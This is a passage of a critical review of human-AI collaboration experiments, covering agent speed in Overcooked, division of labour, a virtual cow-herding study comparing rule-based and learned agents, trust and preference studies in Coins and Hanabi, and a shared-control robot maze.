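A person and an agent can also fail to work together because they act at different speeds. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) took one self-play policy and changed only how often it acted. In their first study, the agent acted on every frame of the game, its native speed. In the second, it acted at intervals sampled from human players. Participants from Mechanical Turk played 20 rounds of Overcooked with a person or the agent, and earned 20 cents for each soup the team delivered.

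| Condition | People recruited | People analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 226 | 124 (62 pairs) |
| Agent at native speed | 101 | 91 |
| Agent at human speed | 109 | 85 |

Complementarity is the mixed team's result divided by that of the all-human or all-AI team, whichever did better. It was 0.13 at native speed and 0.75 at human speed. Even at human speed, mixed teams delivered fewer soups than pairs of people (p = 0.04) or pairs of agents (p = 0.03).

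The mixed teams improved less than the rise from 0.13 to 0.75 suggests, because slowing the agent also slowed the all-AI teams in the denominator. Pairs of agents did better than pairs of people at native speed, but only equally well at human speed.

Roessling and colleagues do not report how many soups each kind of team delivered, so the soup counts in this example are invented. Suppose that human pairs deliver 4 soups per round, and that pairs of agents deliver 12 at native speed and 4 at human speed. The mixed teams then deliver 0.13 × 12 = 1.56 soups at native speed and 0.75 × 4 = 3 at human speed. The ratio is almost six times as high at human speed, but the mixed teams deliver less than twice as many soups.

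The human pairs are a better comparison because both studies used the same 62 pairs. Mixed teams did worse than these pairs in both studies, but the difference was highly significant at native speed (p < 0.001) and only just significant at human speed. Since the samples were similar in size, this suggests that slowing the agent helped, though by an unknown amount.

The agent is a worse partner when it acts faster. Roessling and colleagues point out that its policy had trained only with a partner that acted as often as it did. At native speed, the agent makes many moves between two of the person's moves, so it faces a partner who hardly ever moves, which would have been rare in self-play. The researchers suggest training agents at many speeds. That might well work better than slowing down a trained agent, because the team would keep some of the benefit of the agent's speed.

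The division of labour also changed with speed. The researchers counted who put onions in pots, put soup on dishes and delivered it. At native speed, people did more of all three than the agent. At human speed, the players specialised, with the agent contributing most to placing onions and people more to dishing up.

Roessling and colleagues also divided the team's result by the players' individual contributions, so that a higher number means a more even split. This ratio rose from 1.27 to 1.39 (p < 0.001, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations). They do not give the formula, but if they divided by the larger contribution, as in the complementarity ratio, 1 would mean that one player did everything and 2 that both did the same amount. The busier player's share would then have fallen from about 79% to about 72%, a clear change that would still leave most teams far from an even split.

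The two speeds were tested in separate studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to the fast or slow agent. The researchers also excluded 10% of participants from the first study and 22% from the second. One reason for exclusion was not doing the cooking tasks, so the figures on shares of work omit people who let the agent do the cooking. If the second study had more of these people, the split would look more even than it was. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one speed or the other would settle this without needing a new agent.

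### A level score and a shifting division of labour

The same laboratory had already studied how the division of labour changes with practice. To demonstrate their CoGrid software, McDonald and Gonzalez trained a self-play agent for Cramped Room and had people play 20 rounds with either the agent or another person. After exclusions, the sample was 23 people who played with the agent and 18 human pairs.

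Human pairs improved steadily over the 20 rounds, while the scores of mixed teams did not change significantly. But people in the mixed teams delivered a growing share of the dishes. McDonald and Gonzalez think that these people were probably still learning, but that their learning did not raise the team's score because the agent could do most of the task without them.

If the total stays the same while one player delivers more, the other must deliver less. For example, if a team delivers six dishes per round and the person's share rises from two to four, the agent's share falls from four to two, and the person's extra effort adds nothing to the score. If the person had been making up for a weak agent, the total should have risen.

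Deliveries are also only the last step of the job, so a person who delivers everything may still be doing less than an agent that places all the onions. McDonald and Gonzalez noticed that people seemed to prefer making deliveries over filling pots, which is similar to the specialisation in the later study at human speed. People's growing share of deliveries could therefore mean that they were settling into a role rather than taking over the work.

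Pay may have contributed, because participants earned 3 cents per dish delivered, and anyone who thought this meant only dishes they delivered themselves had a reason to carry the soup. Some may also have thought they were playing with a person, since they sat through a simulated waiting room before the game. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept and report no statistical test of the trend in deliveries, so the trend is best treated as something to test in a larger study.

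Even so, the experiment could detect changes over repeated rounds that most research on human-AI teams would miss. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 review of 50 works, counts only eleven that observed people beyond a single episode. In the CoGrid game, the division of labour was different in the twentieth round from what it had been in the first.

### When people compensate for an agent

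A person compensates for an agent when they do a job because the agent has left it undone. An uneven split of the work, or a growing share for the person, isn't enough to show this. In the invented example above, a mixed team at native speed delivers 1.56 soups. If the person does 79% of the work, they contribute about 1.2 soups. In a human pair that delivers 4 soups, each person's half is 2. The person with the agent would therefore do most of the team's work but get less done than with a human partner. They might be compensating for the agent, or the agent might be getting in their way, and we can't tell which from their share alone.

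People may also take on extra work for the good of the team when nothing is wrong with their partner. Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019), in *Rationality in Joint Action*, had pairs of people pass objects to each other on a touchscreen and choose between paths. Participants chose paths that kept the pair's total movement low, rather than just sparing themselves or their partner effort. Someone who delivers every soup because they stand next to the serving counter could be acting on the same principle.

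To identify compensation, researchers would need to know what each person does alone, with a human partner and with the agent. None of the three main studies measured people playing alone, but *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* did. Its 25 participants played two games by themselves in each kitchen before they met any agent. If a team scores no more than the person does alone, it has gained nothing from the agent, however the two divide the work. The person can also add nothing to what the agent would score alone. One participant wrote that the CoMeDi agent "could work by himself, literally, and get the same 100 score".

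It would also help to look at what people do immediately after an agent fails to act. The records of Biswas and colleagues' games should show whether people went back for the onions the agent had left and carried them to the pot themselves, but the published counts don't cover what happened after an offer went unused.

In the CoMeDi experiment, some agents in Cramped Room would pick up an onion when the team needed a plate, leaving the person to fetch the plate. If the person did not, the agent stood still holding the onion, because no convention in its training covered that situation. The team could not serve any more soup until the person gave in and fetched the plate.

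## A herding task: rule-based and learned partners compared

When Roessling and colleagues slowed down their Overcooked agent, the same policy apparently became a better partner, so how an agent moves can matter as well as what it decides. Most experiments cannot separate movement from decisions, because one network controls both. In November 2026, bin Kamruddin and colleagues separated them in a game in which a person and an agent drive virtual cows into a pen. They compared three kinds of agent that moved by the same equation and differed only in how they chose which cow to drive.

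### The game and the shared movement equation

The pen is a circle with a 4-metre radius in the middle of a walled field of 120 by 90 metres. Players see the field at eye level, so they never see all of it at once. A cow stands still until a herder comes within 10 metres, then moves directly away. A player has to walk round to the cow's far side, drive it towards the pen and back off in time, because a cow with a herder close behind it runs straight through the circle. A trial ends when all the cows have come to rest inside.

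The movement equation comes from bin Kamruddin, Sandison and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling human navigation and decision dynamics in a first-person herding task*, who watched 24 people herd one cow at a time. People first walked to a spot behind the cow, staying far enough away not to disturb it, and then went straight at it. The model reproduces this by steering:

change in turning rate = −b × turning rate + pull towards the spot behind the cow + push away from the cow + push away from obstacles

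The constant b smooths the turns. The push away from the chosen cow fades as the herder gets behind the cow, so the herder starts driving it towards the pen. The obstacles are the pen, the other cows and, with two players, the other herder.

An agent's policy only outputs the number of a cow, or 0 for none, and the equation controls the agent's movement. Any difference in the agents' behavior must therefore start with their choice of cow, which is the main strength of the design. The design also limits how far the results apply to learned agents in general, because even the self-play agent walks like a person and steers around its partner, which an agent that had learned its own movements might not do.

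### Three ways to choose a cow

The first agent follows a rule that the 2024 study derived from human play. It starts with the cow nearest to it in angle, measured from the pen, and then chooses the cow nearest in angle to the last one. If the field were a clock face with the pen at the centre, a herder at 12 o'clock with cows at 1, 5 and 8 o'clock would take them in that order. If two cows lie in nearly the same direction from the pen (within about 20 degrees), the herder fetches the outer one first and collects the inner one on the way.

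The rule predicted the exact order in which people herded three cows in 298 of 378 trials, or 79%, compared with 17% for a random guess among the six possible orders. But a version that used ordinary distance instead of angle reached 74%, so bin Kamruddin, Sandison and colleagues tested ten more people on layouts where the competing rules predicted different orders. The angle rule was right in 72% of those trials, more often than the other rules. With two herders, the agent also skips cows that are closer to its partner. If all the cows are closer to the partner, it takes the one furthest from the partner.

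The other two agents learned to choose with PPO, using a network that received the positions and velocities of all the herders and cows. Their reward for a herd of N cows was

−0.0001 per step, +0.6 ÷ N for each cow penned, −1.2 ÷ N for each cow that escaped

With five cows, penning one earned 0.12 and losing one deducted 0.24. Penning the whole herd earned 0.6 regardless of the herd's size, and a 6,000-step delay would have cancelled that.

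Both agents trained for 150 million steps. The self-play agent practised with other learning agents of its own kind. The agent that bin Kamruddin and colleagues call "human-sensitive" practised with the rule-based agent, a hand-written human proxy, so "proxy-trained" is a more exact name. The researchers kept the two best-performing networks of each kind.

### How the experiment measured similarity to human pairs

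Each of the 62 students worked with one kind of agent and did not know which. They played 24 trials with three, four or five cows, and the analysis covers the last 18. Each of those 18 had the same starting layout as a trial that pairs of people had played in an earlier study, so the researchers could compare both the students and the agents with people in the same situation.

Decision overlap compares which cows a player drove, and in what order, with the choices of 21 people who had played the same role. Fifty times a second, the record shows a 1 for each cow the player is driving and a 0 for the others. A method called dynamic time warping then stretches and compresses two such records to line them up as well as possible, and adds up the remaining mismatches. If one player drives cow A and then cow C, and another does the same more slowly, the mismatch is zero. The score is

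decision overlap = 1 − total mismatch ÷ (length of one record × length of the other)

averaged over the 21 comparisons. A score of 1 means the same choices in the same order.

This formula does not quite fit the published results. Two aligned samples can differ on at most five cows, so the mismatch term is at most 5 divided by the length of the shorter record. People needed about 18 to 30 seconds to pen one cow in the 2024 test trials, and 20 seconds of play is 1,000 samples. All scores should then be above 0.995, but the published differences are as large as 0.060. The researchers probably used fewer samples or scaled the mismatch differently.

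Dividing the mismatch by both record lengths makes slow players look more human. If both records double in length with the same proportion of mismatches, the mismatch doubles but the divisor quadruples, which halves the gap between the score and 1. A difference in decision overlap could therefore partly reflect how long the trials took.

Trajectory overlap compares where players walked. The researchers divided the field into squares and marked those that people in the human pairs had used in that trial. A player's score is the share of the squares they visited that were marked. Someone who crosses 40 squares, 36 of them marked, scores 0.90. The order of the squares does not affect the score, so two players could walk the same route in opposite directions and score the same.

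A high score means that a path is typical, which is slightly different from being human. In the 2024 study's single-player version of this measure, people averaged 0.93 and a simulated herder following the rule averaged 0.97. The simulation scored higher because it stayed close to the average route, while individuals sometimes wandered off it.

### The agents differed, but the people hardly did

The table uses partial eta-squared to show how much the kind of agent mattered. Partial eta-squared is the share of variation associated with the kind of agent, after excluding variation that the analysis attributes to other factors.

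| Whose behaviour | Measure | Partial eta-squared | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Decision overlap | 0.49 | < 0.001 |
| Agents | Trajectory overlap | 0.55 | < 0.001 |
| People | Decision overlap | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| People | Trajectory overlap | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The rule-based agent's paths were the most typical, scoring 0.069 higher than the proxy-trained agent's and 0.118 higher than the self-play agent's. It also had the highest decision overlap, and its lead was clearest in trials with five cows.

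The rule-based agent's better result is unsurprising, because its rule came from people playing this game and the two-player version comes from the same study as the human pairs used for comparison. The difference between the two learned agents is more informative, because they had the same network and reward. Training with the rule-based partner made paths more typical by 0.049 (p = 0.003) and raised decision overlap by 0.031 in five-cow trials, with no clear difference in smaller herds. *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* (Nalepka, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern from related work, in which agents that had trained with a rule-based partner agreed better with novices' decisions than self-play agents did. But the 2026 experiment had only two networks of each kind, so it cannot show how reliably the training method produces this result.

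People's scores differed significantly in only one comparison. In five-cow trials, people working with the rule-based agent had a decision overlap 0.052 higher than people working with the proxy-trained agent (p = 0.042). People working with the self-play agent did not differ significantly from either group.

Bin Kamruddin and colleagues had predicted that people would behave most typically with the rule-based agent, less so with the proxy-trained agent and least so with the self-play agent. If unusual partners made people behave unusually, the self-play agent should have had the largest effect, but the only clear difference involved the proxy-trained agent.

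Comparing the first and last rows of the table also makes people seem to vary less with their partners than they did. Agents of one kind all follow the same rule or one of two networks, so even a small difference between kinds accounts for much of the variation among agents. People differ far more from one another, so the same difference in score accounts for much less of the variation among them. In five-cow trials, the gap between the two groups of people (0.052) was larger than the gap between their agents (0.029).

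### Did people adapt, defer or carry on as usual?

Bin Kamruddin and colleagues conclude that people adapted which cows they chose to the agent, but moved in much the same way whichever agent they worked with. They suggest that people paired with the self-play agent compensated for its odd choices, which would explain why their scores were similar to those of people paired with the rule-based agent.

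People may have compensated for differences between the agents, but people who ignored their partner would also have produced similar scores with every agent. To show compensation, the researchers would need to examine what people did at particular moments, such as after the agent took the cow they were walking towards. Even a change in people's choices would not prove that they had changed their strategy, because once an agent has penned a cow that a human partner would have left, the person has to take a different one.

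The researchers speculate that scores were lower with the proxy-trained agent because people may have seen it as highly capable and left the choices to it, or become less engaged. If people did defer, they should have driven fewer cows than people with the other agents, or waited longer before choosing one. Anyone could check this in the public data, which include all positions, recorded 50 times a second. It is also unclear why people would defer to this agent and not to the self-play agent, since the published results do not show that either one was better at herding.

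A simpler explanation for finding so few effects is that the study was too small. With 62 people in three groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect only if the kind of agent accounted for about 14% of the variation between people. If the true figure was 5.6%, as in the sample, a study of this size would find a significant effect only a little over a third of the time. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, estimates that psychology experiments comparing separate groups need 100, 200 or even more participants to detect effects of a typical size. Averaging 18 trials per person reduces the noise in each person's score, but not the real differences between people.

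Small samples also make the one significant difference less convincing. The researchers ran four main tests on people's behaviour, checking the agent's overall effect and its interaction with herd size on each of two measures. The five-cow result depends on an interaction with p = 0.016, which would not be significant if the threshold were corrected for four tests (0.0125). The result may be a real effect of harder trials or due to chance.

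The game may also have been too easy to reveal much. With three cows and two herders, there are few sensible ways to divide the work, and the agents made similar choices. The researchers acknowledge this and are preparing a version with up to 12 cows and three herders. They also note that the shared movement equation may have made the agents' differences harder for people to notice. Both explanations seem more likely to me than a special human ability to adapt to any partner.

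### Similarity is not success

The published analysis does not cover how quickly the teams finished or how much people trusted their partners. An earlier account of the experiment, in bin Kamruddin's doctoral thesis *Collective decision making in multi-agent systems with applications to human-AI interaction* (2024), divides the results into the same four analyses of overlap. The experiment therefore cannot show which agent made the better teammate.

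An agent may even choose different cows from human pairs because those cows are better targets. *Scaffolding Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents using Dynamical Perceptual-Motor Primitives*, from the same line of research, combined learned target choices with human-like movement and reports that the resulting policies outperformed earlier rule-based agents and did well with simulated novices and experts. A team could therefore be fast even when the agent's choices overlap little with those of human pairs, provided that the person can cope with the agent's choices.

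Earlier experiments suggest that learned agents that do well in simulation often do less well with people. In *A comparison of dynamical perceptual-motor primitives and deep reinforcement learning*, Rigoli, Patil and colleagues (2022) used artificial agents to train novices in a herding task. Agents based on a model of expert human play trained novices as well as human experts did, and people preferred these agents to learned ones. According to Nalepka and colleagues, the learned agents had outperformed humans in simulation but did significantly worse than both the model-based agents and human experts when they played with people.

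The task was harder than the 2026 game, which may explain the larger effect. *Employing Models of Human Social Motor Behavior for Artificial Agent Trainers* (Rigoli, Nalepka and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version on a tabletop touchscreen. The cows wander at random, and two players have to keep four of them inside a small circle for 20 seconds. Most beginners chase whichever cow has strayed furthest. Sweeping back and forth around the herd so that no cow can get out works much better, but only some pairs discover this method.

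In that study, novices who played with a model-based agent spent 80% of the measured time sweeping, compared with 38% for successful pairs of novices. The two groups came from separate experiments, so the comparison is not randomised, and this agent did not use RL. Still, it shows how much a partner can change people's behaviour when there is a useful, unobvious method to learn. There is much less to discover when the cows stand still until someone approaches.

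The 2020 study also tested whether the training lasted once the agent was gone. Members of 20 pairs practised separately, with either the agent or a human expert, and then played two new versions of the game together. The pairs trained by the agent did not differ significantly from those trained by an expert. A similar test with the three 2026 agents would show whether working with those agents had changed how people herd, because everyone would finish with a human partner.

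The way the learned agent moved may partly explain its poor results in 2022. In the doctoral thesis *Assessing human-like artificial-agents from dynamical models of human perceptual-motor behaviour* (2021), which includes the same comparison, Rigoli distinguishes that agent from hybrids, which combine learning with a human-like movement model. This suggests that the agent controlled its own movements, although bin Kamruddin, Sandison and colleagues describe it as a hybrid. If it did move in its own way, people may have struggled more with its movements than with its choice of cows.

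*Action decision congruence between human and deep reinforcement learning agents* (Patil, Bagala and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that people learning a joint task performed significantly worse with a self-play agent than with a rule-based one. People's decisions also agreed less with what the self-play agent would have recommended. The 2026 results do not contradict this, because people can choose the same cows in the same order and still take longer to pen them.

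## Which agents people trust and prefer

The herding experiment did not show whether people liked any of their three partners. People may not want to play again with an agent that helped their team score highly, and outside the laboratory they can often stop using a program they dislike.

Researchers can ask people to rate agents, let them choose a partner, or record reliance, which is how often a person leaves a task or decision to the agent. These three measures do not always give the same result.

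### Generous and selfish agents in Coins

People quickly judge a stranger's warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested whether the same judgements predict which RL agents people prefer.

Their game, Coins, is a social dilemma. Two players of different colours walk around a small room in which coins of both colours appear. A player gains by taking any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour leaves that player worse off. The researchers used two sets of payoffs:

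| Coin taken | Study 1: taker | Study 1: other player | Studies 2 and 3: taker | Studies 2 and 3: other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker's own colour | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Other player's colour | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

The agents learned by self-play for 50 million steps. To make some more generous than others, the researchers gave each agent a target for dividing rewards with its partner and an extra incentive to divide them that way. The target was an angle on a graph with the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and its partner's on the vertical axis, so 0° meant rewards for the agent alone and 45° meant equal rewards for both.

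Agents with a target of 0° learned to collect coins of either colour. In training, two of them together scored about zero. That score would be expected if half the coins they took belonged to the other player, because taking the other player's coin lowers the pair's total by 1 point and taking one's own raises it by 1. Agents with a target of 45° learned not to take the other player's coins.

For the games with people, the researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing its chosen action half the time. That gave them four agents: steady generous, clumsy generous, steady selfish and clumsy selfish.

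In Study 1, 101 people each played twelve one-minute rounds, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents per point. After every round, they rated their partner's warmth, good intentions, competence and intelligence on five-point scales. After every second round, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Study 2 repeated this with 99 people and the other payoffs.

People rated the generous agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones. They preferred both generous agents to both selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, probably because it took fewer of their coins.

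People broadly preferred the agents they scored higher with, but their ratings predicted their preferences better than their scores did. The table shows how much of the variation in preferences each kind of information accounted for (R²). "Agent" means knowing only which agents the person had played with.

| Study | People | Preference | Person's score | Agent | Warmth and competence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
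| 1 | 101 | Stated | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 99 | Stated | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 301 | Actual choice | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Study 3 used a different version of R², so its figures are comparable only with each other.

In Study 1, each extra point of warmth that a person gave one agent over another multiplied the odds of preferring it by 2.23, enough to raise an even chance to 69%. In a separate model, each extra point of score multiplied the odds by 1.12, so it took about seven points, worth 70 cents, to match one point of warmth. Warmth and competence still predicted preferences in a model that also included the score.

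The score probably predicted less in Study 2 because of the new payoffs. In Study 1, a person lost 2 points whenever the agent took one of their coins. In Study 2, they lost only the chance to take that coin themselves, and they gained 2 points whenever the agent took a coin of its own colour, which selfish agents also did. The score therefore showed less about how the agent had treated them, but people still preferred the generous agents.

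In both studies, when agents were rated equally warm, people slightly preferred the ones they rated less competent. McKee and colleagues had not expected this and do not settle on a reason. It may be partly because a skilful selfish partner does more damage than a clumsy one.

The ratings have an unfair advantage over the score in predicting preference, because the same person gave both the ratings and the preference within a few minutes. Someone who enjoyed a round might call the agent warm and prefer it for the same reason. Predicting preference from which agents a person had met is a stricter baseline than using the score, and the ratings improved on it by only 0.05 to 0.10. This is still a real gain, because it reflects differences between people who had met the same agents.

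### Choosing whether to play again

When participants only state which partner they prefer, their answer has no consequences for them, and they may say what they think the experimenters want to hear. In Study 3, McKee and colleagues therefore gave 301 new participants a choice that the experimenters carried out. Each participant played one round with a randomly assigned agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play another paid round with the same agent or alone.

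Warmth mattered about as much as before. Each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds of playing with the agent again (odds ratio 2.1, 95% interval 1.69 to 2.65), while competence made no clear difference (p = 0.88). This is good evidence that the earlier preferences did not come only from politeness.

Participants chose between playing with the agent and playing alone, so people who prefer to play alone would have turned down even their favourite agent. Participants also had little basis for judging whether they would earn more alone, which may be one reason their score with the agent predicted their choice so poorly.

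Participants' comments were surprisingly emotional. One wrote of a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character." Others felt guilty about taking points from generous agents. McKee and colleagues say this guilt conflicts with the finding in *Algorithm exploitation* that people readily exploit cooperative machines. But people can feel guilty about exploiting an agent and still do it, so the comments alone do not refute that finding.

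### Similar scores but different ratings in Hanabi

It is hard to tell why people like a generous agent in Coins, because it is both pleasant to play with and good for their earnings. In the card game Hanabi, the two players share one score, so an agent cannot gain at its partner's expense.

The players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, with the cards in each pile in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding a card earns a token back. The game ends early after three wrongly played cards, and the highest possible score is 25.

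*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two of the best agents then available. One, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules. The other learned with Other-Play, a form of self-play that shuffles the colour names between the two copies of the agent, so that they cannot develop a secret meaning for, say, a red hint. They can still develop conventions that treat all colours alike. Some Other-Play agents, for example, use colour hints to tell their partner to discard the fifth card, which a person would be unlikely to guess.

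Each of 29 people played three games with SmartBot and three with Other-Play, without knowing which agent was which. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). But in a final comparison, participants favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding, reliability and skill. Neither agent was clearly favoured on the remaining question, about mental effort. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. "At this point, I don't know what the point is," one of them said.

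Three participants expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot even though they scored higher with Other-Play, the learned agent. Over three games with each agent, one scored a total of 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, another scored 68 and 48, and the third scored 57 and 28.

Most of the dislike of Other-Play came from the 19 participants who considered themselves experienced. They rated it clearly lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that this is useless with an unpredictable partner.

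The final comparison favoured SmartBot on trust, but the ratings of "I do not trust the agent" after each game showed no significant effect of agent or experience. People may notice a difference only when they compare two partners directly, or the study may have been too small to detect it in separate ratings.

With 29 people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in scores. Everyone received $10, and only the highest scorer won an extra $50, so most participants had little financial reason to care which agent scored better.

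### Later Hanabi agents

People now rate some learned agents above rule-based ones. In a 2025 experiment by Siu and colleagues, 241 people each played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a set of eight. The three agents trained with Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings. In this method, the first-level agent takes hints literally, and each higher-level agent plays as if its partner were the agent one level below.

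The larger experiment also gives less support to SmartBot, whose teamwork ratings were about the same as Other-Play's. This matches the novices' ratings in Siu and colleagues' 2021 study but not the strong overall preference for SmartBot, although they say it agrees with their 2021 findings.

Scores and ratings were again only weakly correlated, even though participants now earned a dollar for each point of their average score. The correlation was 0.20 without an agent that played at random, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Success with unfamiliar AI partners did not predict high ratings either. Other-Play and a related agent called Any-Play did best with such partners, averaging about 16 points, but people rated both poorly.

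Obvious blunders seem to matter more. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43% were about a card that the agent had enough information to identify as unplayable.

The researchers also estimate that if an agent discarded cards it knew to be playable one percentage point more often, its teamwork rating would fall by 9 points on a 35-point scale. That figure is doubtful because it is based on only seven agents, none of which made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time.

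There is more evidence on how people rate learned agents than on whether those agents score as well with people as a human partner would. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives a best average Hanabi score of 15 for rule-based agents playing with people, and an average of 17 for human pairs on an online site. In an earlier small test by its developers, Other-Play scored 15.8 with people. The players and decks differed, so these scores are only roughly comparable.

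### Agents trained with human demonstrations

If people dislike agents whose moves they cannot understand, learning from human players might help. In *Human or Agent*, Bliek, Cansev and Beckerle (2026) trained some RL agents with demonstrations from people of different skill levels and others without human data. Participants then rated how well each agent performed and how much they trusted it. One experiment was online and used the video game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. The other used a physical robot and a wire-loop task, which involves guiding a loop along a bent wire without touching it.

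In Seaquest, people trusted agents trained with expert data significantly more than the other agents. They also tended to trust videos of human beginners even though the beginners performed worse, but those differences were not always significant. In the wire-loop task, trust depended on whose data the robot had learned from, while performance ratings depended mainly on the training method.

Bliek and colleagues conclude that trust depends partly on how human-like the behaviour looks. The beginner videos fit that explanation, but the advantage of expert data is weaker support for it, because expert demonstrations can make an agent both more skilful and more human-like. At least in the online experiment, these ratings also measure something different from those in Hanabi, because people judged play they had watched rather than a partner they had depended on.

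### When the best-scoring agent is the least popular

The clearest conflict between score and preference comes from agents that did not use RL. *Human-AI Collaboration* tested five agents in a target-catching game, where each agent planned its route by searching through possible sequences of targets. The agent that ignored its partner gave the best team score when targets were scarce, but it was the least popular. Each of the 287 participants compared two agents, and they chose this one in only 20% of its comparisons when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful.

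Another agent used the same search but left alone any target the person was about to catch. People chose it in 65% and 62% of its comparisons, and its considerate behaviour barely lowered the team's scores in this game.

The gap between a person's score and the agent's predicted which agent the person chose, while neither score alone clearly did. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, people also avoided agents that took targets people were already heading for.

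A model using scores and other records of play correctly predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using questionnaire answers correctly predicted 84% when targets were scarce and 81% when they were plentiful. As in Coins, some of this advantage comes from overlap between the questionnaire and the choice being predicted. One item asked about enjoyment, and someone who has just said they enjoyed playing with an agent has almost stated their preference.

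A follow-up with 93 people tested two objections. Answering a questionnaire first might have drawn attention away from the score, so participants chose before the questionnaire in one half of the experiment and after it in the other. The order made almost no difference to how accurate the predictions were. Participants might also have cared too little about points, so those whose teams scored in the top half of their group received $2 extra. The agent that ignored its partner was still the least popular, at 31%, while the considerate one rose from 64% to 74%.

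The bonus was small, and the choice people made after the first half had no consequences, because they met the same two agents again in the second half, disguised by new colours. The test would be stronger if people had to play their next paid rounds with the agent they chose.

### Why trust and reliance can differ

Someone can trust an agent fairly well and still refuse to rely on it when a mistake would be serious. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) measured reliance by how often people stepped in to stop a robot from picking up an object. In its model, a person weighs the robot's chance of success, which depends on trust, against how bad a failure would be.

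Suppose a person thinks the robot has a 90% chance of success, and each success earns 1 point. If dropping a plastic cup loses 1 point, letting the robot try is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points. If dropping a vase loses 20 points, letting it try is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points. The person should leave the cup to the robot but stop it from touching the vase, even though their trust in it is the same in both cases. In the experiment, the robot could build trust by picking up objects successfully, and people who trusted it more stepped in less often for high-risk objects.

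Reliance is therefore the most useful measure for studying how people will use an agent, as when doctors receive advice from a learned treatment policy. It is a poor measure of liking, because a Hanabi player who has given up on an agent and no longer tries to guide its play may seem to rely on it heavily. Choice of partner can show liking without reliance, since people may choose an agent because it is pleasant and then overrule it whenever something important is at stake.

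### How results colour ratings

People usually rate an agent after they know the game's result, and a good result can make them think better of the agent even if it did nothing to cause it. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, found signs of this in two earlier experiments in which a simulated robot scouted possibly dangerous buildings and advised people whether to wear protective gear. The experimenters had scripted the robot's sensor readings, so everyone with the same version of the robot received the same sequence of good and bad advice. Any difference in results between those people came from their own decisions to follow or ignore it.

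People who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, for example as more concerned about their welfare. In the first experiment, with 199 people in this analysis, each additional correct decision out of 24 was associated with a rating 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 159 people and a robot that used RL, the rating was 0.10 points higher for each additional correct decision out of 45. Ten more correct decisions would be associated with a rating about one point higher, although the robot had given the same advice. The results for ratings of ability and integrity were less consistent.

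The analysis accounted for how often people followed the robot, but the result is still a correlation. People who paid closer attention may have both made better decisions and understood the robot better. Gurney and colleagues therefore propose an experiment that varies participants' mood while keeping their results similar.

Results seem to have affected people's opinions less in Hanabi. In the 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues found only a small correlation between the score and ratings of how well the team was playing (r = 0.28), and no significant correlation between the score and ratings of the agent's own play.

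Hanabi would also suit an experiment on how a game's result affects people's ratings of an agent, because some shuffled decks are much harder than others. Experimenters could choose easy and hard decks in advance and randomly assign them to people playing with the same agent. Any difference in average ratings between the two groups would then come from the deck and the result it led to. Giving every agent the same mixture of decks would also keep luck from favouring one of them, although a better agent would still get higher ratings partly because of its better scores. To measure what people think of an agent's behaviour alone, experimenters could hide the score until after the ratings, or have other people rate recordings that stop before the end of the game.

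## Shared control of a robot: when person and agent adapt to each other

Most of the agents described so far had stopped learning before people worked with them. In a few robot experiments, the agent kept learning while it worked with someone, so it could adapt to that person.

### A maze that needs two players

In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) built a large version of the maze toy in which a player tilts a board to roll a ball past obstacles. A robot arm holds a 50-centimetre square tray, and the ball has to pass through a gap between two walls and reach a hole near one corner. The person tilts a smaller tray, and the robot copies that tilt along one axis. The agent controls the other axis, so neither the person nor the agent can solve the maze alone.

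Five times a second, the agent receives the ball's position and velocity and the tray's angles and turning speeds. It gets no other information about the person. It then chooses how fast and in which direction to turn its own axis. The reward is −1 for each step and +10 for reaching the hole. Until the ball first reaches the hole, every step earns −1 whatever the agent does, so the reward does not indicate which moves are good.

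The agent learns with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a policy network alongside networks that estimate the value of actions. It maximises

average of Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

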